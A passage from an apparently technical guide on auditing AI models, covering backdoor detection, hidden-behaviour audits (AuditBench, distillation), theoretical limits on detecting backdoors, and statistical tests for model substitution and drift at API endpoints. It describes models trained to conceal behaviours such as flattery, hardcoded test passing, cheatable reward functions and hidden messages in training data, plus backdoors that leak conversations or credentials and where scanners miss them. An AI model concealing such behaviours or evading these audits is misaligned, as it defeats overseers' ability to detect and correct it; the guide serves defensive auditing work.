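In each part, an input along v produces an extra output along u, and σ gives the strength of the effect. The program keeps the 20 strongest parts of each matrix, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model.

3. It runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For every direction u, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations.

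4. It flags any later input that falls outside these ranges, then widens the range to include it.

5. The examiner can also remove an activation's component along a flagged direction and see whether the behaviour stops.

For example, suppose ΔW has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). It has one part, with v = (0.6, 0.8), u = (1, 0) and σ = 1. The modification adds (1, 0) to the output for the input (0.6, 0.8) but nothing for the input (0.8, −0.6), because it affects only inputs with a nonzero component along v. A low-rank adapter of rank 16 can add at most 16 such parts to a matrix, so the top 20 would contain the whole change.

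An ordinary input causes a false alarm only if it sets a record. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance that the next one sets a record on any of t directions is at most about 2t/n. With 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1 per cent after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, in which a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. For eight of them, WeightWatch flagged between 93 and 100 per cent of the triggered replies. For the ninth it flagged only 67 per cent, probably because its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. In the text of their paper, however, Zhong and Raghunathan claim at least 93 per cent for all nine. The false-alarm rate was 0.7 per cent or lower throughout.

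These are strong results, but WeightWatch detects a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it is more useful after an incident than before one. An examiner with the service's logs could run the saved requests through the model and read those that produce values outside the range seen so far. The order of the requests matters because the program widens this range after each alarm and may not flag the same trigger twice.

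The method can also show what a developer concentrated on during fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had another AI model summarise the most extreme ones for each direction. In the Qwen model, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the OLMo and Llama models. Qwen used emoji in half of 50 test replies, compared with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama. However, none of OLMo's directions concerned politics, even though about 2 to 4 per cent of its fine-tuning data did. A missing direction therefore doesn't show that the developer left a subject out of the training data.

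### Comparing activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject affects a model's activations even when the model reads about something else. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. Record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens.

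2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each of the five positions.

3. Translate each average difference into words. One technique, Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating the previous word. The model then continues with words related to the difference.

4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers neutral questions. This exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added.

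One of the test models had learned false facts about baking. When the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing a cake-baking manual instead. Another model, trained only on sequences of numbers, had acquired a preference for cats. The top ten words that Patchscope produced for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

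The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent could also put five questions to both versions of each model. It identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the models, but gave a detailed and accurate description for only 30 per cent. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no clues from the activations managed 39 per cent and 1 per cent respectively.

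The clues still worked when the researchers replaced the direct parent, a chat model, with the base model it came from. This helps if the examiner can't obtain the direct parent.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by favouring baking-related text on every input. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent on average could no longer identify the subject. General chat training left little or no trace. The 91 per cent figure therefore applies to narrow fine-tunes, and an examiner should expect much less from a commercial model trained on varied data.

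### Comparing learned features

A single activation usually mixes many ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and f is how strongly that feature is active. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as legal language or insults. An examiner can run the same text through both models, list the features whose activity changed most, and strengthen or suppress each one to see whether doing so affects the behaviour.

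OpenAI researchers used this two-step comparison to study a model that became broadly malicious after a narrow fine-tune. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, explain its main weakness: the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. They propose latent attribution, which uses only the misbehaving model:

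1. Find prompts to which the model sometimes responds badly and sometimes well, and collect a pair of replies to each.

2. Estimate how much each feature contributed to each reply. The estimate for a feature with direction d at one token of the prompt is

   δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation and ā is its average over many prompts. The gradient g shows how the loss would change if the activation changed slightly. The loss is higher when the model assigns the reply a lower probability.

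3. Average the estimates over the prompt, subtract the good reply's score from the bad reply's, and average over all the pairs.

4. Strengthen or suppress the highest-scoring features, and have another model grade the new replies.

Suppose g · d is −0.4 and (a − ā) · d is 2. Then δ is 0.8, so returning the feature to its average level would raise the loss by about 0.8. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, the reply would become less than half as likely. The formula is an approximation, and it can be poor if the gradient changes much between the two levels. But it is fast, and the researchers' autoencoders typically have two million features, too many to test separately.

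The method was tested on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of replies, and on one that endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could change the behaviour than the top 100 from the two-model comparison. The feature that ranked first was the same for both models. It responded to angry political writing, and strengthening it in a normal model made the replies provocative and extreme.

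Latent attribution needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it can only help explain a problem that is already known. An examiner who doesn't know what is wrong would have to start with the two-model comparison. Both approaches also need a suitable autoencoder. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an autoencoder trained without examples of a backdoor in use will have no feature for it.

### AuditBench: internal access against good questioning

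Looking inside a model is worth the trouble only if it tells the examiner more than careful questioning would. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared the two approaches on models with known hidden behaviours. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Always flatters the user |
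| Emotional bond | Tries to make the user attached to it |
| Self-promotion | Slants summaries in its own favour |
| Deference | Agrees with users who are wrong |
| Increasing pep | Becomes much more excitable as a conversation goes on |
| Defending objects | Grows protective of the dignity of inanimate objects |
| Animal welfare | Withholds information that might help someone harm animals |
| Contextual optimism | Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback |
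| Opposition to AI regulation | Is sceptical about specific AI laws |
| Secret loyalty | Subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions |
| Invented citations | Makes up sources on AI safety |
| Hardcoded tests | Passes off code that only handles the test cases as a full solution |
| Flawed rewards | Writes reward functions (scoring rules for training) that a model can cheat |
| Data poisoning | Hides messages about AI welfare in text it expects others to train on |

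For each of 14 behaviours, the researchers trained some models on sample conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every model not to admit to the behaviour, using either only examples of answers that concealed it or a stricter method, KTO, that also penalised confessions. With two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of concealing it, this produced 56 models.

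The investigator was an AI agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
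|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

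The three best tools all study the model's responses rather than its internals. They use a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts, then give the investigating agent all the responses. Without that help, the agent used the same techniques badly. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

The five internal tools helped only with models trained on documents and the milder concealment method, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6 per cent on the same models. The internal tools made almost no difference for models trained on conversations with milder concealment, and they reduced success by between 3 and 4 percentage points for KTO-trained models.

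Internal evidence helped the agent investigate a model that opposed AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one run out of 16 by chatting and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features about regulation and government. But two of the external tools did better, with 15 successes out of 16. No internal tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. The agent succeeded there by having the model write users' messages, because some of the users it made up claimed to work at Anthropic.

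The agent also misread good evidence. In a model that hardcoded test cases, the autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The honesty adjustment made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

AuditBench is good evidence that examiners should question a model thoroughly before examining its internals. It is weaker evidence against comparing a model with its base, because none of the 13 configurations did that. A more capable investigator might also make better use of the five internal tools. On the hardest models, which combined conversation training with KTO, no tool, internal or external, beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

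#### Questioning a distilled copy

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained a student model on a suspect AuditBench model's replies to ordinary chat prompts, then questioned the student. They hoped the student would pick up knowledge of the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it.

The experiment used the original Llama 70B model as the student and tested the 14 AuditBench models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. When asked most directly, these suspect models described their hidden behaviour in 22 per cent of replies on average, and the students described it in 65 per cent. The 65 per cent figure uses the best result from each student's training run. A separate AI auditor that did not know the hidden behaviours saw three randomly chosen replies at a time. It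 identified at least the subject of the behaviour in 78 per cent of attempts with the students and 38 per cent with the suspects.

The researchers checked whether distillation alone makes models confess. A student trained on a harmless model's replies described 12 of the 14 behaviours at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other two up to 16.5 per cent of the time. An examiner would need to make the same comparison before relying on a confession. Removing every example that openly showed the behaviour from the modified model's replies made no significant difference, so the student trained on those replies must have picked it up from subtler patterns.

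The technique failed in two cases. When the student was a smaller Llama model with different starting weights, it confessed in only 18 per cent of replies, less often than the suspects did. With KTO-trained suspects, the rate rose only from 0.3 to 7 per cent. Prasanna and colleagues did not test models trained on conversations.

Distillation therefore makes AuditBench's easiest group of models even easier to audit, but does little for the harder ones it was tried on. It also works by questioning, so it doesn't strengthen the case for internal tools. It does give an examiner another reason to obtain the original weights, because the best student was the model the suspect was made from.

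### Searching for backdoors

Ordinary questioning is much less useful against a backdoor, because the examiner would have to guess the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 32,000 years.

Some detectors instead monitor how the model's outputs respond to each request. Zhong and Raghunathan compared WeightWatch with one of these, BEAT, on five backdoored models. With the false-alarm rate set at 2 per cent, BEAT caught between 0.3 and 32 per cent of triggered prompts, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7 per cent. BEAT's developers had reported better results, but they measured false alarms on 100 short, harmless prompts. The new test used more varied requests, including attempts to get round the models' safety rules.

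A backdoor can be triggered by the length of the input rather than a particular word. Researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo demonstrated one such backdoor, MetaBackdoor, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). In one test, once a conversation passed 700 tokens, the model tried to email it to an outsider in 75 per cent of trials. The three defences tested either failed or caught the backdoor by accident. Retraining the model on clean data for an unrelated task left the attack working about 40 per cent of the time. Examiners should test long conversations as well as unusual phrases, and they can't assume a later fine-tune has removed an earlier backdoor.

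In another demonstration, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered the trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the researchers said that "almost nothing you run today would notice". That warning is reasonable for file scanners and network monitoring, but an examiner with Alibaba's original weights could at least see that the file had changed and where.

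Some backdoors require only very small changes to a model. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted one, BadEngram, by altering about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. It targets a built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes edits to as few as six neurons that could make an AI agent run commands. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has several hundred thousand neurons.

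Edits this small would barely affect an overall similarity score, so a tool that traces lineage could report a normal lineage. If the original weights are available, a small edit is easier to locate than a large one, because subtracting the original weights gives zero everywhere else. A small malicious edit is harder to find inside a genuine fine-tune, where nearly every weight differs anyway. WeightWatch might miss BadEngram even with the original weights, because the published version checks only two matrices in each layer and not a separate memory.

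An examiner without the original weights has fewer options. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method directly to the suspect model's weights, and it worked perfectly on some models but hardly better than chance on others. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models, which the company describes as practical for checking large numbers of them. A clean result from any scanner doesn't rule out a backdoor that the scanner wasn't designed to find.

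### Undetectable backdoors

There are also mathematical limits on detection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Consider any test that runs in a reasonable time and answers yes or no. A backdoor is undetectable if

|Pr(yes for the clean model) − Pr(yes for the backdoored model)|

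is negligible for every such test. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks extremely fast as the attacker uses a longer secret key.

Their first result covers examiners who can only query the models. It applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. An attacker can backdoor the classifier so that finding even one input on which the original and backdoored versions disagree is as hard as forging a signature, even if the examiner can query both as often as she likes. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help her create new ones.

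The second result is stronger but narrower. Even examiners who have the complete model and its training data can't tell whether the model contains a backdoor, but the proof applies only to certain simple networks, which pass the input through a layer of random numbers and train only what comes after it. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the random numbers. The proof depends on the assumption that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve, which many cryptographers believe. The paper gives a similar result for another type of simple network, based on a different assumption.

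The first result means that an examiner who holds the original weights can't count on finding a backdoor by running both models and comparing their answers. She can still compare the files and see the change, even if she can't tell its purpose. The theorem rules out finding a triggered input by search, but if the logs contain one, she can replay it on both models and see the difference.

The second result concerns a model that was backdoored during its original training, so there is no earlier clean version to compare it with. The result is a good reason to doubt any claim that a scanner can detect every possible backdoor. But it hasn't been proved for large language models, and it doesn't show that the backdoors people plant in practice are undetectable. WeightWatch found most of the backdoors it was tested on.

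An examiner with trusted original weights may not need to work out what the modification changed. If the suspect file is supposed to be identical to the original, she can reject it because the hashes differ. If it is supposed to be a fine-tune, its owner can discard it and fine-tune the original again with trusted data. Neither remedy works if the original already contained a backdoor, because both files would then contain it. Subtracting one file's weights from the other's would also cancel it out.

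## Testing which model an endpoint serves and whether it has changed

The customer of an endpoint has no files to hash or compare, and usually sees only text. She may suspect substitution, for example that the provider is serving a 4-bit copy under the full model's name, or drift, for example because a prompt that worked in March fails in June. She can test for either by comparing the endpoint's answers with reference answers to the same prompts. For substitution, she gets the reference answers from the published weights or from an official service that she trusts. For drift, she uses the endpoint's own earlier answers, so she has to save some before anything goes wrong.

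### The two-sample test

Models usually pick tokens at random, so two samples from the same model will differ a little. The examiner has to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the problem formally. P(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the same probability for the endpoint, with the same temperature and other settings. The two hypotheses are:

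H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every test prompt x and every answer y

H₁: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x) for at least one prompt and answer

In the simplest version, the examiner counts one answer. Suppose she asks for a random colour. "Blue" makes up 60 per cent of 500 reference answers and 52 per cent of 500 new ones, or 56 per cent of all 1,000. Then

z = (0.60 − 0.52) / √(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.08 / 0.0314 ≈ 2.5

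A gap this large in either direction has a p-value of 0.011, which narrowly misses a 1 per cent threshold. If "blue" really had fallen by eight percentage points, a test with this many samples at the 1 per cent level would detect the change only about half the time (a power of about 50 per cent).

Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so counting them is no use. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. They then calculate a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

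distance = (average matches within the reference sample) + (average matches within the endpoint sample) − 2 × (average matches between the samples)

For example, if two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It would be close to zero if both samples came from the same model. To get a p-value, the program can pool the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and count how often the distance between the groups is at least as large as the distance between the original samples.

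### False alarms from repeated testing

A p-value of 0.01 is weaker evidence of a change if the customer runs the test every day. At the 1 per cent level, a daily test of an unchanged endpoint gives about one false alarm in 100 days. The chance of at least one in that time is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of daily tests below 1 per cent, the customer would act only on p-values below 0.01/365, or about 0.00003. In the colour example, this raises the smallest difference she could report from about 8 percentage points to about 13. She would need more answers per test to regain the lost power.

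The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and is less strict. The examiner sorts the p-values of m tests and compares the smallest with α/m, where α is the acceptable rate. She compares the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. She needs all the p-values at once, so the method suits an audit of many endpoints better than daily monitoring of one.

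She could also wait for a second alarm. Two false alarms in a row would have a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the tests were independent, but tests that share a reference aren't independent. If the 500 saved answers happened to include too many blues, that error would affect every later comparison. A larger reference sample reduces this problem, but it must be collected before the endpoint changes.

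### Audits for substitution

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served versions of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights run at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and failed it only if it differed from both. One set of 25 prompts asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and the smaller models also received coding and general instructions. Each test used an average of ten answers per prompt. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half the results were significant at the 1 per cent level, with a Bonferroni correction for the three sets of prompts.

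Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and on the Wikipedia prompts its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Unusual sampling settings could also produce a large distance, so this doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model. Larger distances went with larger differences in coding accuracy, but only moderately, so a failure doesn't show that answers got worse either. The audit is more than two years old and is weak evidence about the same companies today. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and states that no audited company saw the work before publication.

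Studies disagree about the test's power. In simulations with an average of ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues detected a median of 77.4 per cent of quantised and watermarked models at the 5 per cent level. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that power on smaller models stayed below 20 per cent and was usually close to 5 per cent, the rate at which the test would flag identical models by chance. They also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different serving software. An examiner should therefore measure the power and false-alarm rate on the model in question before relying on a pass or a failure.

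#### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tried to identify models from very short answers. In July 2026 he tested 165 models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. He gave each model ten tasks, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages, usually 30 times each. Models asked to choose at random favour some answers over others, and the favoured answers differ between models. When asked in English for a number up to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

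Bruckner compared the answer frequencies p and q of two samples by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

This measure is 0 when the samples have identical answer frequencies and 1 when they share no answers. He averaged it over the 40 combinations of task and language.

| Samples compared | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
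| The same model at two providers | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

With the best single threshold, the method wrongly rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3 per cent of impostors. Using only eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 one-word requests, raised both rates to 10.6 per cent. The whole study cost about $34, so such a check is inexpensive.

An error rate of 7.3 per cent is still too high to justify an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would correctly flag about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 that served the right one. The real figures would probably be worse, because Bruckner took his genuine pairs from the same pool of answers. When he used a reference from a different provider, the chance that a genuine pair looked closer than an impostor pair fell from 97 to 88 per cent.

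Ten of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model were further apart than the closest 5 per cent of different-model pairs. Bruckner overstates this result by saying that the ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, since 95 per cent of different-model pairs also exceed that threshold. Two providers' versions of Llama 3.2 3B were 0.716 apart, well above the median for different models. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was only 0.141 from an open Qwen model. That is a good reason to ask Writer how it made the model, although similar outputs are weak evidence that one model was derived from another.

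#### Ventor-QTest

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, used a smaller and more controlled test in August 2026. They compared seven routes to a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's official service, which supplies token probabilities. One of the seven was the official service itself, as a control. They sent 12 fixed prompts to each route 50 times, sorted the one-token answers into categories and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference:

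D = Σ q ln(q/p)

Here p is a category's probability in the reference and q is its share of the route's answers. In the colour example, a fall from 60 to 52 per cent gives a divergence of 0.013, and a fall to 36 per cent gives about 0.12. Small samples produce a positive divergence even if the underlying distributions are the same, so the researchers estimated this excess by simulation and subtracted it.

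The official service scored −0.0007, with a p-value of 0.515. The six third-party routes scored between 0.12 and 0.57, each with a Holm-corrected p-value of 0.00035. That seems to be the lowest value that Wu and colleagues' 20,000 simulations could give, so the p-values can't be used to rank the routes. The differences are convincing for these 12 prompts at the time of the test. But Wu and colleagues calculated the p-values as if the reference probabilities were exact, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from text which component differed. They work for Tencent, whose cloud business competes with some of the companies they tested.

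An average can hide occasional bad answers, so the researchers also had each route write 20 passages of 500 tokens and measured how improbable they were under the official model. The route through DigitalOcean had one of the lower average divergences among the third parties but the most erratic passages. Its success rate on a set of computing tasks was 82.6 per cent for the quarter of tasks with the least model output and 13.6 per cent for the quarter with the most. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer tasks give a route more chances to go wrong, but the drop is weak evidence for this because longer tasks are probably also harder for any model.

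None of these tests is reliable against a provider that recognises test queries and sends only those to the advertised model. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes them from stricter checks that also fix the random seed used to pick tokens. Cryptographic or hardware proofs could replace the statistical tests.

### Tracking an endpoint over time

A drift test has to be cheap enough to run repeatedly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent endpoints the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate from one request to the next, so the researchers averaged them over many requests. Their statistic is

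S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average values in the two samples and n is the number of different tokens seen. In laboratory tests on altered open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. The main limitation is access, because only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned these values.

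The researchers monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025. The monitoring periods totalled 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would have allowed around 3,750 false alarms, so they instead reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three in 11.3 years of combined monitoring, while the other seven providers, which mostly serve open-weight models, had 34 in 31.5 years. Customers therefore could not assume that a service would stay the same because the model's weights were published. However, nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The researchers mention contacting four providers. Two did not reply and two would not discuss details, although one of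 the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the provider had changed the tokenizer but not the weights.

#### Prompts on a knife edge

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need token probabilities. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer. At a very low temperature, most prompts give the same answer every time, and would still do so after a small change to the model. Border inputs are much more sensitive to such changes. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share of their combined probability rises only from 50 to 50.25 per cent. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds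 in its favour become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Send many short random prompts to the endpoint at temperature zero, three times each. Keep up to five prompts that produce more than one answer.

2. Send each of these prompts 50 times to establish how often each answer appears.

3. Send each prompt three more times at every later check and compare the new answers with the saved ones. If an answer that used to alternate has settled on one token, the model has probably changed.

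Exact ties are common in practice because computers round the scores, although in theory they should almost never occur. Small variations between requests then break a tie either way. The researchers found border inputs on 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched.

They then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. To exclude brief disturbances, they counted a change only if the answers had stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition, but only one of these changes has been directly confirmed. Together AI's public changelog shows that on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model.

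### Changes without a new model

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied how often a service changes behind a fixed name. OpenAI's replies can include a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration that handled the request. Between March and May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names, using the same prompt and settings each time. Replies under each name contained between 37 and 223 different codes. Even for names with a fixed date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, no single code accounted for more than 19 per cent of replies.

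They assume that these are changes in serving and that no model was replaced, but they did not test this. They also did not compare the answers, so their claim that so much variation would defeat tests based on outputs is unproven. In the 2025 monitoring, the same dated GPT-4o model showed no detectable change for about six months, which suggests that configurations can change without much effect on the answers. The study does show that an examiner shouldn't treat a new code as evidence of a new model.

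The table lists common causes of a difference that don't involve a new model.

| Cause | How it affects the answers | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | The server handles several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change how it rounds | Repeat the same request at busy and quiet times |
| Numerical precision | Calculations with fewer bits round more coarsely | Run the reference weights at each likely precision |
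| Hardware | Different chips and compilers round or order calculations differently | Run the reference weights on more than one type of chip |
| Routing | Some requests reach servers with different settings or faults | Record times, regions and server codes, and see whether the answers fall into separate groups |
| System prompt | New standing instructions change tone, refusals or favourite answers | See whether the bill counts more input tokens than the customer sent |
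| Stored answers | The service repeats an old answer instead of generating a new one | Look for identical answers that arrive unusually fast |

A change in numerical precision is a harmless cause of different outputs only if the provider has disclosed it. A customer who pays for the full-precision model and gets an undisclosed 4-bit copy has received a substitute, even if the provider regards it as the same model.

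To separate these causes from a new model, an investigator should first measure how much the endpoint's output varies over several days. Batching and hardware usually cause fluctuations around a stable average, whereas an update causes a lasting shift from a particular date. A new system prompt or a change of precision can also cause a lasting shift, so timing alone isn't enough to show that the model is new.

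The next step is to build a reference for each explanation. If the endpoint differs from the full-precision weights but matches a 4-bit copy, quantisation is the better explanation. If it matches neither but closely resembles another model, substitution becomes more likely. The size of the difference also helps, because Gao and colleagues found model swaps much easier to detect than quantisation or watermarking. But Bruckner's results for different providers show that the ranges overlap. For a closed model, the customer can't run the weights herself and will probably need the provider's deployment records to determine which explanation is right.

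Some changes to a model served under a fixed name do come from training. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The name stayed the same, so a researcher who had tested the model a week earlier could not use it to tell whether her results still applied.

### GPT-4 and prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

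Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model could therefore score 100 per cent by always answering "yes", or zero by always answering "no", without being able to recognise a prime. The result could reflect a change in GPT-4's default answer rather than a loss of mathematical ability. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou added an equal number of composite numbers, they still found a large decline in accuracy, from 84 to 51 per cent, but the lower figure is about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time.

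The behaviour had changed, and a two-sample test would have detected this with very few questions. The mistake was to treat a change in answers as a measure of ability. Chauvin and colleagues also note that the two versions were openly different, so the study was not a case of undisclosed drift.

### Anthropic's serving faults

In August 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the company's serving systems and denies that Anthropic ever lowers quality because of demand. This is the company's own account, but it is unusually detailed.

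The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8 per cent of requests until 29 August, when a routine change sent more traffic to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent.

The second fault was a misconfiguration on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might contain Thai characters.

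The third fault was a mismatch in numerical precision. Some parts of the system calculated token probabilities at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could rank different tokens as most likely, and the system sometimes dropped the most likely token. In late August, engineers corrected the mismatch and removed an earlier workaround. Removing the workaround exposed a separate compiler bug that sometimes returned completely wrong candidates for the next token. Whether the bug appeared depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were on.

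Anthropic's quality tests missed the three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause.

A customer's two-sample test would probably also have missed the routing fault at first. Suppose the wrong servers answered "blue" 52 per cent of the time and the right ones 60 per cent. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the overall share would fall by only 0.064 percentage points. The customer would need nearly 8 million answers in each sample to have an even chance of detecting that drop at the 1 per cent significance level. With 16 per cent of requests misrouted, they would need about 19,000 in each.

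Those figures apply only if each request is routed independently, but Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it. One customer could have found a large, persistent difference that looked like a new model while another found nothing. An investigator who suspects a routing fault should combine tests from several accounts and locations before concluding that the provider has replaced the model.

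## Cryptographic and hardware proof of which weights ran

Verifying a model's files doesn't show whether a server used them to answer a customer's request, and comparing answers gives only statistical evidence. A signed receipt naming the model adds little because, as Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next*, it comes from the party under suspicion. Better evidence can come from the server's hardware, an auditor who repeats the calculation, or a mathematical proof.

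### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a processor signs a statement about the software it is running. Some server chips, including NVIDIA's H100 GPU, have a protected mode for this. A typical check has five steps:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.

2. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running record:

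   mₙ = H(mₙ₋₁ ‖ H(softwareₙ))

H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Changing, omitting or reordering any piece changes the final value, which engineers call the measurement.

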